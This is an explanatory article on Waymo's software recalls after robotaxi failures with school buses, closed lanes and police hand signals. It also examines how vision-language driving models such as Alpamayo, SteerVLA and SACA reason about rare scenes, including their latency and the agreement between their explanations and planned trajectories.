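The second recall of November 19 followed a collision in which a Waymo car was obeying an officer directing traffic by hand at an intersection when something briefly blocked the officer from view. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. Claims Journal reports that the new software improves the cars' response to manual commands from police and other emergency staff, and that Waymo finished installing it on November 6.

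The car had therefore detected the officer and interpreted the instruction correctly. It apparently stopped following the instruction once it could no longer detect the officer. A human driver told to wait will keep waiting when a lorry passes between them and the officer.

Programming the same patience is hard. A car that holds still until it sees a new signal may block the intersection long after the officer has left, but if it stops following the instruction too soon, it may pull out into traffic that the officer has just waved through. The car has to estimate whether the officer is still there, using what it saw a few seconds earlier and how other drivers are behaving. Hogan adds complications, such as a bystander waving cars through a red light, or an officer diverting traffic onto a freeway that the robotaxi is not allowed to use.

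### Other companies

Waymo appears most often in this section partly because its fleet is so large. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recalled only 270 vehicles in May 2025, after one of them collided in Las Vegas with a car whose movements the software had predicted wrongly. Waymo's 4,488 cars entered closed lanes 11 times in the autumn. At that rate, a fleet of 270 would have had fewer than one such incident over the same period. A clean record at that size would therefore be weak evidence of better driving, especially since Zoox did not use freeways.

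The rules for disclosure differ as well. NHTSA's crash-reporting order does not cover a car that drives into a closed lane and hits nothing, so the public usually learns of such an event only through a recall, a police citation or a video. Most Teslas that use the company's driving software have a human driver who is supposed to correct mistakes before they become incidents. Outside the United States there may be no equivalent of a Part 573 report with a dated chronology. When a Baidu robotaxi with a passenger on board fell into a construction trench in Chongqing, China, in August 2025, the public learned of it from pictures and local news. The event suggests that construction zones are a problem for other companies besides Waymo, but no cause was stated, so nobody outside Baidu can tell whether the car failed to detect the trench or misjudged it.

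### Where the decision went wrong

Waymo's explanations point to three different faults.

In the Phoenix events, the cars passed the closure signs without recognising that the ramp was shut. The traffic break was probably a recognition failure too, since the car must have detected the patrol car but behaved as if its weaving had no meaning.

The school-bus cases were ranking errors. The car detected that it was next to a stopped school bus but gave more weight to a mistaken assessment that it was in the way. Some or all of the seven Bay Area cars may have made the same kind of error with the cones, but Waymo's "and/or" wording is too ambiguous to tell. Wilkins quotes a similarly broad description of the autumn fault, "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. The flooded-road case fits this pattern less well. The car detected the danger but responded too weakly, and Waymo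 named no competing hazard that would explain why it did not stop.

The collision at the intersection happened because the car lost track of an instruction that it had already understood.

These faults need different fixes. A generative model's broad knowledge could help a car recognise a traffic break or an unusual arrangement of signs. It would have helped less when the car had already identified a school bus or deep water and then chose badly. In those cases the model would also need sound priorities, and at the intersection it would need a reliable memory of the last few seconds.

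### Were these situations unforeseen?

Most of the situations that driverless fleets have handled badly were not unforeseen. Every American driving manual covers school buses, and Waymo had written software for them. Its cars could already detect water that might be impassable. Highway agencies had planned the Phoenix closures in advance. In each case the developers had anticipated the situation but missed a flaw in how their own system responded to it. Nobody at Waymo seems to have expected that predicting other drivers' intentions better would make a car pull away from a school bus too early.

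After April 2026, freeway construction zones were also a known hazard, which put them in Area 2 of the SOTIF grid. Seven months later, Waymo still had not reduced the risk enough to move them into Area 1, the category for known scenarios that are not hazardous.

The case of the officer hidden from view was more plausibly unforeseen, because it combines two ordinary things, a hand signal and a blocked line of sight. The traffic break may also have been unforeseen, although Waymo could have learned about such breaks beforehand. They are fairly common on California's freeways, where its cars had driven for years before public rides began there in November 2025.

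Recall filings are a biased sample for this question. A company files one when it finds a defect, and defects are much easier to find when several cars have made the same mistake. A bizarre event that happens once and hurts nobody will rarely lead to a recall. We can therefore learn a good deal from the filings about recurring failures, but very little about how often cars meet something entirely new or how well they handle it.

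### Did the fixes generalise?

The fixes for construction zones did not generalise far enough. The measures that followed the Phoenix events dealt with freeway closures, but a month later cars entered closed lanes by driving between cones. The June software addressed recognition, priorities and speed, but by October cars were in closed lanes again. Three more incursions occurred about three days after the November 6 update.

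In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, Koopman responded to the June recall by questioning how Waymo validates its quick fixes at all. He asked whether the difficulty might be a side effect of moving to end-to-end machine learning. That is possible, but the school-bus filing gives it little support. The fault there came from an interaction between a prediction method and a separate feature for keeping out of the way, and a fully modular system could fail the same way.

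Koopman also asked why Waymo had not declared its quick fixes as recalls from the start, and how many other fixes the public has never heard about. Waymo tends to file recalls after making the repair. It finished the school-bus update more than three weeks before reporting the defect. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), which Waymo submitted in May 2025, concerns software that a November 2024 release had already replaced. Repairing first is good for safety, but it makes it hard for outsiders to count how many fixes worked and how many didn't.

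Waymo's cars may handle many construction zones correctly for each one they wrongly enter. The June software could have removed most of the risk and still left 11 incursions in 40 days. Nobody outside the company can check this, because Waymo has not published how many closures its cars encounter. The rate of incursions per closure, before and after each update, would show more clearly than a list of incidents whether the software had reduced the risk.

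Hogan expects the remaining problems to be solved the same way, "recall by recall". That will be slow if the tail of rare situations is heavy, and in these cases a single repair often failed to cover even the situation that prompted it. Potter reports that the DMV wants proof that Waymo's cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway hazards before it reopens the freeways to them, and that it has set no date for a decision.

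## How would a generative model choose a response in real time?

Fixing faults through recalls cannot prepare a car for a situation that has not yet caused a fault. A generative model might respond sensibly to a police traffic break even if no engineer had considered one. It would have to recognise what the officers were doing, and its answer would have to reach the planner before the car pulled out to overtake. Researchers and companies have taken several approaches, which differ in how much of the driving the model does and what the car does while it waits for an answer.

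### What web-scale training might add

A model trained on nothing but driving logs can learn about traffic officers only from those its fleet has driven past. The web has far more examples of officers directing traffic, along with driving manuals that explain their signals and news reports about cars swept away by floods. A model trained on this material may learn that a raised palm means stop, or that brown water across a road is dangerous, even if neither appears in its driving logs.

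General-purpose models can already interpret many such scenes. Vanhoucke, in *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*, describes a VLM that was asked about parking at a particular spot at 4 pm on a Wednesday and correctly answered that the driver could stay for up to an hour. A Waymo researcher's talk, summarised by AI Engineer (2025), covers a harder case, in which a traffic light stays red but a person directing traffic overrides it. In another example from the talk, Google's Gemini model correctly identified a rare, safety-critical road event and picked out a petrol station in the distance.

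A car may need to understand what it sees even when the road looks clear. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a burning vehicle ahead with enough free space to drive past it. A planner that considers only free space would keep going, but a VLM can signal that the car should turn around or take another route.

The same general knowledge is much less useful for deciding exactly where the car should go. The web has plenty of advice about keeping away from burning vehicles, but little that connects a camera image to a distance in metres and a steering angle. Waymo has found that VLMs lack the spatial awareness to drive on their own. Any design that uses a VLM therefore needs a way to turn a general understanding of the scene into a precise trajectory.

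### A slow adviser beside a fast planner

One solution is to keep a conventional planner and let a VLM advise it. *DriveVLM* (Tian, Gu and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version built at Tsinghua University and the Chinese carmaker Li Auto. The VLM describes the scene, analyses it and then plans in stages. Because VLMs reason poorly about space and need a lot of computing power, the team paired it with a conventional driving pipeline in a combination called DriveVLM-Dual.

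In this hybrid, the VLM takes camera images and outputs a rough trajectory at a low rate. The conventional branch locates objects in three dimensions and refines the trajectory at a high rate, according to *LightEMMA* (2025). The two branches run asynchronously, so the conventional branch uses the VLM's latest output without waiting for a new one.

Waymo's current system divides the work in a similar way, but its VLM does not have to propose a trajectory. Waymo describes three components:

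| Component | Takes in | Puts out |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor Fusion Encoder (fast) | Camera, lidar and radar data over time | Objects, their attributes and embeddings |
| Driving VLM (slow) | Camera images and text prompts | Embeddings, descriptions and reasons |
| World Decoder | The outputs of both | Predictions about other road users, and the car's trajectory |

Embeddings are lists of numbers that encode what a network has extracted from its input. They can carry more detail than a short sentence, but engineers cannot read them directly. Waymo trained the Driving VLM using Gemini, then fine-tuned it on the company's own driving data. Waymo calls the VLM's contributions "hints" and considers VLMs too slow for real-time control. It gives no update rate for either encoder, though Waymo's *A look under our trunk* (2026) describes the car as constantly making decisions within milliseconds.

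Suppose a car with these components comes up behind a patrol car that is running a traffic break. The fusion encoder detects a slow vehicle and measures its sideways movement. The decoder might plan to overtake if it had only this information. Meanwhile, the VLM processes the camera images and should produce a hint that police are holding back traffic. The decoder combines the hint with the positions of nearby vehicles and plans to stay behind.

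This could go wrong at several points. The VLM may not recognise the weaving, since any single image of it looks like an ordinary lane change. Even if it does, the hint may arrive after the car has started to overtake. The decoder may also give the hint too little weight, because it has learned from ordinary driving that an open lane is usually safe to use. That would be the same kind of ranking error as in the school-bus cases. Finally, the hint may expire too early, so that the car overtakes halfway through the break, or too late, so that it crawls along an empty freeway.

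Waymo published this architecture 11 months before one of its cars tried to pass the patrol car on Interstate 280. The Waymo car probably had a VLM on board, and if so, the VLM did not prevent the attempt. Outsiders cannot tell whether the VLM's interpretation of the scene was wrong, came too late or had too little influence on the decoder.

### One model that explains and then drives

A VLA performs the whole task with a single model. The best-documented example is Alpamayo, a family of open models that the chip maker NVIDIA launched in January 2026 for developers to adapt and test (NVIDIA, 2026). For each scene, an Alpamayo model generates a short text explanation, then a trajectory.

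*Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the released code to identify the model's inputs and outputs. Alpamayo 1 takes the four most recent images from each of four cameras, captured ten times a second. It also takes the car's path over the past 1.6 seconds and a text prompt asking for reasoning followed by a trajectory. It outputs 64 pairs of numbers, each giving the car's acceleration and the curvature of its path for one tenth of a second, so the plan covers the next 6.4 seconds.

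In *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), NVIDIA explains how it trained the model. Earlier datasets often paired driving clips with vague advice to be cautious, or with irrelevant reasons such as sunny weather. Some explanations cited events that happened after the driver's decision, because the labellers had watched the whole clip.

For its Chain of Causation dataset of 700,000 clips, NVIDIA had labellers mark the moment of decision and list only the relevant evidence from the two seconds before it. They chose at most one decision about speed and one about steering from a fixed list, then wrote a short explanation linking the decision to its causes. NVIDIA estimates that about a tenth of the clips need human checking, and it uses large models such as GPT-5 to label clips automatically. Some of what those models learned from the web therefore reaches Alpamayo through their labels, long before a car has to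 use it.

The trajectory comes from a separate decoder that uses flow matching, a method for turning random noise into a realistic sample in small steps. During training, NVIDIA takes the control sequence *a* from a real drive and mixes it with random noise *ε*:

a_t = t·a + (1 − t)·ε

Here t runs from 0 (all noise) to 1 (the real sequence). The decoder learns to estimate a − ε, which is the direction from the noise to the real sequence. When the car is driving, the decoder starts from pure noise and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction it estimates:

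a_(t+δ) = a_t + δ·v(a_t, o, r)

In this formula, v is the estimated direction, o is what the car has observed, and r is the explanation. With δ = 0.1, the decoder needs ten steps. A simple model of vehicle motion then converts the accelerations and curvatures into a path a car can physically follow. In NVIDIA's timing test, five flow-matching steps took less than 0.01 seconds, while generating the trajectory one token at a time, as a language model generates words, took 0.22 seconds.

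Training a model on good explanations does not guarantee that its trajectory will match its explanation. NVIDIA therefore added reinforcement learning, in which the model generates several answers for a scene and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. A larger reasoning model grades each explanation from 0 to 5. A rule-based check gives 1 point if the explanation and the trajectory agree and 0 if they don't. A third score covers collisions, jerkiness and distance from an expert driver's path.

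When NVIDIA rewarded only the explanations, their average grade rose from 3.1 to 4.5, but the agreement score fell from 0.62 to 0.53. Rewarding agreement as well raised the agreement score to 0.85. A convincing explanation is therefore weak evidence that the car will do what the explanation describes, unless developers have specifically trained for agreement.

The fixed list of decisions may limit the model in unforeseen scenarios. It covers yielding, stopping, changing lanes, pulling over and turning round, but not reversing, which a car might need to do at the edge of a flood. The agreement check also gives 0 points whenever it cannot match the explanation to a listed decision, so training discourages unusual responses even when they would be right.

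### The traffic break again

Alpamayo would have a different problem with the police traffic break. Its four images per camera, taken a tenth of a second apart, span only 0.3 seconds. A patrol car drifting sideways at 1 metre per second would move just 30 centimetres in that time, so the model could hardly detect the weaving. It would have to infer the traffic break from the flashing lights and the patrol car's position across a lane line. The newer Alpamayo 2 Super also uses four images per camera in the simulator settings NVIDIA provides.

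If the model interprets the scene correctly, it can choose to follow the vehicle ahead from the list of decisions. But the list also includes speeding up to pass a slower vehicle, which would be the normal choice if the slow vehicle weren't a patrol car. Even if the model's explanation is right, the decoder might produce a trajectory that doesn't match it.

The model then starts again with new images and the car's recent path, but without its own previous explanation. When the patrol car reaches the far side of the freeway, the lane in front of the robotaxi may look clear, and the model may plan to accelerate into it. The robotaxi would then lose track of the officers' instruction, as in the collision at the intersection. A longer video or a record of its recent decisions would help, but the model would have more to process.

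Engineers could at least read the explanations afterwards to check whether the model had recognised the traffic break. How much they would learn depends on how strongly the text influences the trajectory. When asked for several possible trajectories, Alpamayo 1 normally writes a separate explanation for each. When Jeon and colleagues made it use one explanation for all of them, the trajectories remained about as varied as before. The wording may therefore have only a limited effect on the trajectory, although the separate explanations may also have been very similar.

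### Steering a driving model with language

Fine-tuning a VLM to output trajectories can damage the general knowledge it was chosen for. To try to avoid this, *SteerVLA* (Gao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between two models that communicate in ordinary language.

The high-level VLM takes an image from the front camera, a navigation instruction such as to turn left at the next junction, and the car's speed and heading over the past six seconds. It generates brief reasoning and then a command, such as to slow down quickly and move slightly right before stopping at a sign. The low-level VLA takes the camera image, the car's recent speed and heading, and the command, but not the reasoning. It outputs one set of points spaced a quarter of a second apart, which sets the speed, and another spaced a metre apart, which sets the path. Conventional controllers turn these into steering,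 throttle and braking.

This works only if the commands are detailed, and few driving datasets contain detailed language, so the team had a Gemini model label recorded drives. Gemini first identified the basic manoeuvre from the car's path drawn over the camera image. It then used the speed and heading to add detail, so that "continuing straight" might become accelerating normally and then drifting slightly right.

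In one of the team's examples, an accident blocks the road and the car in front moves into the oncoming lane to get past. The high-level model should infer that traffic in both directions is sharing that lane, and command a cautious start. Driving logs may include very few such scenes, but the low-level model only has to carry out the cautious start, which it can learn from everyday driving.

Engineers can also inspect a readable command before the low-level model acts on it. Alpamayo 2 Super offers a simpler version of this idea, as it can output decisions such as yield or stop for a separate planner to carry out. The disadvantage is that the low-level model receives only the information in the command. If the command is to follow the car ahead slowly, and the patrol car then moves aside, the low-level model has no information indicating that it should still hold back, so it depends on a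 new command arriving in time.

SteerVLA currently produces commands too slowly for real-time driving. The low-level model waits for a new command at every step, and in the CARLA driving simulator the system takes 20 steps per second. Gao and colleagues measured a delay of 2.51 seconds on a single graphics processor, about 50 times the length of a step. A simulation can pause while the models finish, but on a real road traffic would keep moving during the delay. The team did not try to make the system faster but plans to do so before using it on real roads.

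### Preparing responses in advance

A car can also begin working on a response before it needs one. Scenario-Aware Collision Avoidance (SACA) does this for imminent crashes. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) designed it around the time to collision, which is how long the car has before an impact if everyone keeps moving as they are.

When the time to collision falls below 5.5 seconds, SACA predicts three likely ways the scene will develop and compares each with a memory bank of earlier cases. If a predicted scene is more than 90% similar to a stored one, SACA prepares the stored response without further checks. If the similarity is between 70% and 90%, it first applies a rule-based safety check. Below 70%, it sends a large language model a text description of the scene, including positions, speeds, risk scores and the likely intentions of nearby drivers, and prepares the response the model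 recommends.

At 1.3 seconds to collision, SACA compares the actual scene with the ones it has prepared for. If one matches, the car immediately carries out the prepared response. Otherwise it falls back on ordinary automatic emergency braking or steering. Another language model reviews the outcome afterwards and adds the case to the memory bank.

The model chooses from eight options, ranging from doing nothing to a controlled drift that turns the car sideways. In one test, a real car approached a junction while the software simulated a truck speeding in from the left. The model calculated that braking would not be enough and that the car could not swerve left because of a pedestrian. It chose a drift to the right, so that the truck would hit the rear of the car instead of the cabin.

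This design is quickest when a scene resembles an earlier one. An unforeseen scenario is more likely to fall below 70% similarity and need the language model, which is much slower. The model had 4.2 seconds to answer, but took an average of 5.7 seconds in the junction tests and 5.3 seconds in tests on a one-way road, so in an average run the car would have had to use the emergency fallback. The model's fastest answers took 3.7 and 3.5 seconds. Zhao and colleagues assessed performance using only the runs that finished in time, so their results describe what SACA could do with a faster model.

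A high similarity score can also be misleading. Two street scenes may have the same parked cars, speeds and road layout, but if a ball has just rolled into the road in one of them, the vehicle should respond differently. If the score gives the ball little weight, it could still pass the 90% threshold, and the system would skip the safety check.

### How far does the car travel before it has an answer?

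At 30 metres per second, or about 67 mph, a car covers 3 metres in 0.1 seconds and 60 metres in 2 seconds. Language models generate text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. If a model needs 40 tokens of reasoning and generates 50 per second, generating them alone takes 0.8 seconds, during which the car travels 24 metres.

*FlashDrive* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports the delays of Alpamayo 1.5, the second version of NVIDIA's model, before and after the team made it faster. The table compares these delays with those of the other systems.

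| System | Time for one answer | Distance at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo-R1, timed by NVIDIA | 0.099 s | 3 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5, after acceleration | 0.151 s | 4.5 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5, before acceleration | 0.717 s | 21.5 m |
| SteerVLA | 2.51 s | 75 m |
| SACA's language model, junction tests (average) | 5.7 s | 171 m |

NVIDIA describes its model as running in real time, while Li and colleagues call the later version, Alpamayo 1.5, far too slow for safe driving. Both tests used the same type of workstation graphics card. The difference is mostly in how fast the models generate text. NVIDIA reports 40 tokens in 0.07 seconds, or about 570 per second, while the later test measured 56 per second. Model size is the most likely explanation. Most of the driving experiments in *Alpamayo-R1* used models with 0.5 or 3 billion parameters (numbers learned in training), and Alpamayo 1.5 has 10 billion.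 NVIDIA's experiments also focused on two cameras instead of four. Both claims can therefore be true, but a developer can't assume that the larger model's abilities come with the smaller models' speed.

The delay can be almost twice as long as the delay in the table. If something happens just after the model has taken in its images, the model must finish its current answer before starting one that includes the new event. For Alpamayo 1.5 before acceleration, the delay could be 1.4 seconds, or 43 metres of travel.

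### Making the answer arrive sooner

The most important method is distillation, in which engineers run a large "teacher" model on many scenes and train a smaller "student" model to reproduce its outputs. Waymo does this because its teacher models are too big to run in a car. NVIDIA recommends the same approach for Alpamayo 2 Super, which has 34 billion parameters. At two bytes each, the parameters alone would take up 68 gigabytes of memory. NVIDIA intends the large model for development work in the cloud and smaller distilled models for the vehicle.

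Waymo believes that distillation preserves the performance of the large models. That is plausible for situations that are common in the student's training data. Rare ones are a greater concern, because a small model cannot hold everything a large one can, and training favours whatever appears most often. The teacher's knowledge about ducks and brooms might be among the first things lost, although it was the reason for using a web-trained model. Developers can reduce this risk by including many unusual scenes in the distillation data, but they have to think of those scenes or find them first.

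Shorter reasoning also saves time. Alpamayo 1.5 typically uses about 16 tokens to reason, and generating them still accounted for 38% of the delay that Li and colleagues measured. They made text generation 4.7 times faster with speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts several tokens at once and the large model checks them together. The large model accepted an average of 5.6 tokens at a time. *Reasoning-aware Speculative Decoding for Efficient Vision-Language-Action Models in Autonomous Driving* (2026) applies the same technique to the explanations of Alpamayo-R1 and another driving model, AutoVLA.

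Speculative decoding works well here because explanations of ordinary driving are short and predictable. In an unforeseen scenario, the small model's predictions would probably be wrong more often, so the large model would have to generate more of the text itself. Developers should measure delays in such scenarios separately because an average over ordinary driving could understate them.

The other speedups don't depend on predictable text. About three-quarters of the images in each cycle were also in the previous one, so Li and colleagues reused the earlier results and processed only the new images. They also skipped four of the eight flow-matching steps because the middle steps barely changed the trajectory, and they stored much of the model at lower numerical precision. Together with more efficient software, these changes cut the delay from 0.717 to 0.151 seconds with little loss of accuracy.

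Running the slow model asynchronously lets the car keep driving safely while it waits for an answer, but the answer takes just as long and may be out of date when it arrives. If it takes 2 seconds, the car has travelled 60 metres in that time, and the patrol car may have changed lanes. In *ETA* (2025), the large model processes predicted future scenes in advance, and a small model adjusts the result at every step. *From Representational Complementarity to Dual Systems* (2026) reduces computation by calling the VLM only when the fast planner's trajectory gets a low score.

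Faster hardware helps all of these designs. Waymo has increased its on-board computing power twentyfold in eight years. It has designed its own chips to process raw sensor data, and together they perform more than 1,000 trillion operations per second. The computer has two halves that normally share the work, and if one fails, the other takes over. A car also has to cool its computer and limit the computer's electricity use, so response times measured on a workstation may not hold in a car.

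A developer could avoid the limits of on-board hardware by sending images to a much larger model in a data centre. But the car would then depend on a mobile connection, which can be slow or missing in a tunnel, on a rural road or in a crowd leaving a stadium. A storm that floods a road may also cut power to nearby phone masts. SACA used a cloud service, and in the junction tests its average response time was at least 2 seconds longer than its fastest. Waymo's cars make their real-time driving decisions entirely on board. A cloud model could still give useful advice once a car has stopped safely, but the car should be able to stop without it.

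### Which surprises leave time to reason?

Some surprises develop slowly enough for a model to reason about them for seconds. Suppose a car travelling at 30 metres per second is 200 metres from a closed ramp when the signs come into view. Firm braking at 6 metres per second squared would stop it in 75 metres. If the model takes 2 seconds to understand the signs, the car travels 60 metres before braking and stops with 65 metres to spare. With an average SACA delay of 5.7 seconds, it would travel 171 metres before braking and would not stop in time. Slowing down while the model reasons would help in both cases.

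In a sudden cut-in, by contrast, another car might swerve into the lane 15 metres ahead, moving 10 metres per second more slowly. With the same braking, the robotaxi needs 8.3 metres of the gap to match the other car's speed, so it has to start braking within 0.67 seconds. If the car cut in right before Alpamayo 1.5 took its next images, the model would just miss this limit before its inference was accelerated and meet it comfortably afterwards. A model that needs 2 seconds would respond after the crash. A fast planner should handle the cut-in by itself, since it doesn't need to know why the other driver swerved.

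The hardest cases, such as the ball rolling out between parked cars, require both broad knowledge and a quick reaction. A VLM may predict that a child could follow the ball, but this helps little if the car has to wait for an explanation before it brakes. Engineers would need to train the fast planner to make that connection in advance, through distillation or additional training data. Reasoning while driving is therefore most useful for surprises that develop over several seconds.

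Most of the failures in Waymo's recalls involved situations that developed slowly enough for a model to reason about. Closed ramps have warning signs, a traffic break can last for minutes, and a stopped school bus stays in place. A model with a delay of a second or two could have helped if it recognised the situation and the planner gave its advice enough weight. Delay is a serious obstacle to letting a large model do all the driving, but a much smaller one to using it as an adviser.

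### What is on the road and what is still research

Waymo is the clearest example of a company using a VLM in a driverless fleet. It has described the VLM as part of its system since December 2025, and says that the software on its cars mirrors the structure of its large foundation model. The cars run a version distilled from that model, and a separate validation layer checks the trajectories it produces. Waymo has not given figures for how often the VLM's hints change what a car does, so outsiders cannot judge how much the VLM contributes to the fleet's safety record.

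Tian and colleagues put DriveVLM-Dual on a production vehicle in 2024 and showed that a slow VLM and a fast planner could work together in a real car. NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1 has driven in city traffic without human intervention during testing, but a successful demonstration reveals little about rare failures. NVIDIA now licenses the whole Alpamayo family for commercial use. Its *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* presents the largest model mainly as a tool for training, labelling and evaluating the smaller models that would run in cars.

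SteerVLA has been tested only in simulation and by comparing its planned paths with recorded drives. SACA has run in a real car, but only in staged tests with inflatable or simulated obstacles.

Companies disagree about how much control to give a single learned model. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing end-to-end systems, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that Waymo had tried purely end-to-end systems and found they could not meet its safety standard at the scale of its fleet. He pointed out that even the best models hallucinate, and that a car cannot take back an answer once it has acted on it. Waymo has a commercial interest in this view, which favours companies with long experience and large amounts of driving data. But Waymo's design relies heavily on learned models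 too, so the dispute is mainly about whether a single model's output should reach the steering and brakes without an independent check.

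## Do generative models drive better in rare situations?

In most published tests, generative models plan better in rare situations than earlier learned planners. The gains are modest and seem to come largely from training the models on explanations of good driving. Generating explanations while driving has added little or nothing in the studies that tested it separately. Researchers have also found that a model's explanation often doesn't match its trajectory.

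### How researchers score a plan

In open-loop testing, researchers give a model a recorded scene and compare its planned trajectory with the path the car actually took. The usual measure is average displacement error, the mean distance between the two paths over the next few seconds. It takes little computation, but it counts stopping a metre early the same as driving a metre too far to the left, even though the first is usually fine and the second may hit a road worker.

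In closed-loop testing, a simulator carries out the model's plan, generates the resulting camera view and feeds it back to the model, which then plans its next move. A small steering error can therefore grow into a crash, or the model can recover from it.

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-loop dataset that Waymo built for rare situations. Software searched 6.4 million miles of driving logs for 11 categories of scene, such as construction, cut-ins and debris, and flagged about 0.1% of the distance. Human reviewers kept about 30% of that. The dataset contains 4,021 segments of 20 seconds each.

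Waymo also had expert raters score, from 0 to 10, three possible trajectories at critical moments. A model's Rater Feedback Score depends on how closely its plan matches the trajectories the raters preferred. The model can therefore get credit for a sensible response that differs from the recorded one, such as driving partly off the road to avoid an emergency.

### Training on explanations

The clearest evidence for the proposal comes from an experiment that changed only the explanations. For *nuReasoning*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) selected 20,000 difficult 20-second clips from the logs of Motional, a driverless-car company, and added three kinds of label. Spatial labels describe where objects are and how they are moving, decision labels describe what the driver did and why, and counterfactual labels indicate whether other actions would have been safe.

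The team then trained several versions of one VLA on the same clips, with the same trajectories to imitate. They scored each planned trajectory as follows:

score = collision × road × (0.3 × progress + 0.2 × comfort + 0.5 × human-likeness)

Each part runs from 0 to 1. The first two measure whether the car avoids collisions that would be its fault and whether it stays on the drivable surface. Because they multiply the rest of the score, a dangerous plan scores badly even if it is smooth.

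| Explanations used in training | Planning score (out of 100) | Average displacement error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.98 | 1.94 m |
| Decision | 70.91 | 1.68 m |
| Spatial | 70.64 | 1.60 m |
| All three kinds | 73.09 | 1.56 m |

None of these versions generated text while planning, but Huang and colleagues also trained one that wrote out its decision and reasons first. It scored 70.23, slightly below the comparable version without text, and took 1.7 seconds per plan instead of 0.2. At 30 metres per second, a car would travel 45 metres in the extra 1.5 seconds.

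A likely reason is that the explanations affect what the network learns to detect. To predict why a driver braked, it has to identify the relevant pedestrian, and the trajectory decoder can then use the same information. Once the network has learned to do this, writing out the explanation may not help.

Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, drafted the decision labels with access to what the driver did next, so the labels may help a model imitate the recorded driver, which raises its score. But the collision score also rose from 94.9 to 96.3, and the road score from 92.1 to 96.3, so closer imitation probably doesn't explain the whole improvement.

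NVIDIA found a similar pattern in *Alpamayo-R1* when it fine-tuned a model with 0.5 billion parameters in three ways. On a set of difficult scenes, the version that learned only trajectories had an error of 0.994 metres over six seconds. Adding short labels for the car's actions reduced the error to 0.928 metres, and using full explanations instead reduced it to 0.868 metres. About half of the improvement came from naming the action without giving a reason. Full explanations reduced the error by 13% on the difficult scenes but only 5% on a broader test set, which fits the idea that they help most when driving is hard.

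Model size and extra data made about as much difference. In separate tests, a model with 7 billion parameters had an 11% lower error than one with 0.5 billion, and training on 2 million video segments instead of 100,000 lowered the error by 14%.

These figures also make the model look more precise than it would be on the road. For each scene, it generated six trajectories, and NVIDIA counted only the one closest to the recorded path, which isn't available when a car is actually driving. When NVIDIA measured the single most likely trajectory from a model of the same size, the average error was about 2 metres.

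### Removing the reasoning

Alpamayo-R1 both learned from explanations and generated them, so NVIDIA's comparison cannot separate the two effects. In *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) came closer to separating them by removing the reasoning from already trained models. They tested the models on KITScenes LongTail, a set of 1,000 scenes they recorded over two years, including road closures, accidents, construction zones and bad weather.

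Each plan received a score from 0 to 10 based on a comparison with several reference trajectories. A crash scores 0, a safe plan that ignores the navigation instruction scores up to 4, and one that resembles the expert's plan scores up to 10. The two Alpamayo models did best, with 4.69 and 5.06. UniAD and DMAD, two end-to-end planners that don't generate reasoning, scored 3.29 and 3.52.

Wagner and colleagues conclude that reasoning models generalise better to rare scenes. The Alpamayo models' scores support this but don't show that reasoning was the cause, because the models tested also differ in size and training data. AutoVLA also generates reasoning but scored only 3.13.

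The next table compares four driving models under three conditions: as built, with their reasoning removed, and with a simple motion model carrying out the actions their text describes.

| Model | As built | Reasoning removed | Stated actions carried out | Scenes where text and trajectory fully agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 2 | 5.06 | 5.10 | 4.69 | 14% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 4.69 | 4.81 | 4.30 | 16% |
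| OneVL | 3.91 | 3.85 | 4.42 | 39% |
| AutoVLA | 3.13 | 3.30 | 3.90 | 29% |

Removing the reasoning made three models slightly better and one slightly worse. Wagner and colleagues also made the Alpamayo models choose words more randomly, until their text was nonsensical. The trajectories became only moderately worse, probably because the decoder gets most of its information directly from the camera images.

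This is compatible with the gains in nuReasoning, because the Alpamayo models had already learned from explanations, and removing the text afterwards does not undo what they learned.

### When the words and the trajectory disagree

Wagner and colleagues checked ten models and found that at least one action described in the text disagreed with the planned trajectory in 50% to 97% of scenes, depending on the model. A model might describe slowing down and moving left around a closure, then plan to continue straight ahead at the same speed. The test is strict because all four steering and speed actions must match. On average, 56% of Alpamayo 2's individual actions matched.

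NVIDIA's agreement score for Alpamayo-R1 was much higher, at 0.85, but NVIDIA checked only for general agreement on speed and steering, used its own data, and had trained the model to pass the check. The agreement may be weaker in unfamiliar scenes.

For eight of the ten models, carrying out the stated actions gave a better score than following the model's own trajectory. These models seem better at choosing a response than at turning it into a path. That supports designs like SteerVLA, in which one model issues a command in words and another drives.

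Only the Alpamayo models had trajectories that scored higher than their words. Their reasoning may still have been sound, because a short description omits much of a path's detail. Even the expert driver's actions scored only 5.93 after the same conversion into simple actions and back.

Wagner and colleagues argue that reasoning text is more useful for auditing a model than people often assume, because it tends to describe a better action than the one the model takes. That seems to overrate its usefulness to an engineer investigating a crash. If the text has little influence on the trajectory, the engineer can't learn from a sensible explanation why the car did something else.

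### Descriptions as an input to the planner

Language had a clearer effect when researchers gave it to the planner as a separate input. *HERMES* (Tang, You and colleagues, 2026) used a large cloud-based VLM to describe scenes from Waymo's dataset in advance, including the hazards and a recommended response. A small planner then combined these descriptions with the camera images, the intended direction and the car's recent motion.

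HERMES had a Rater Feedback Score of 7.39 on Waymo's test set, while four other planners built on vision-language or vision-language-action models scored between 6.32 and 7.17. It scored highest of the five in 10 of the 11 categories. Its lowest category score, 6.44, was for scenes Waymo had hand-picked as challenging.

Tang and colleagues measured how much each input contributed on a separate validation set, where the full system scored 6.81. The score fell to 6.21 without the descriptions and to 5.51 without the car's recent motion. The descriptions helped, but less than half as much as the motion data.

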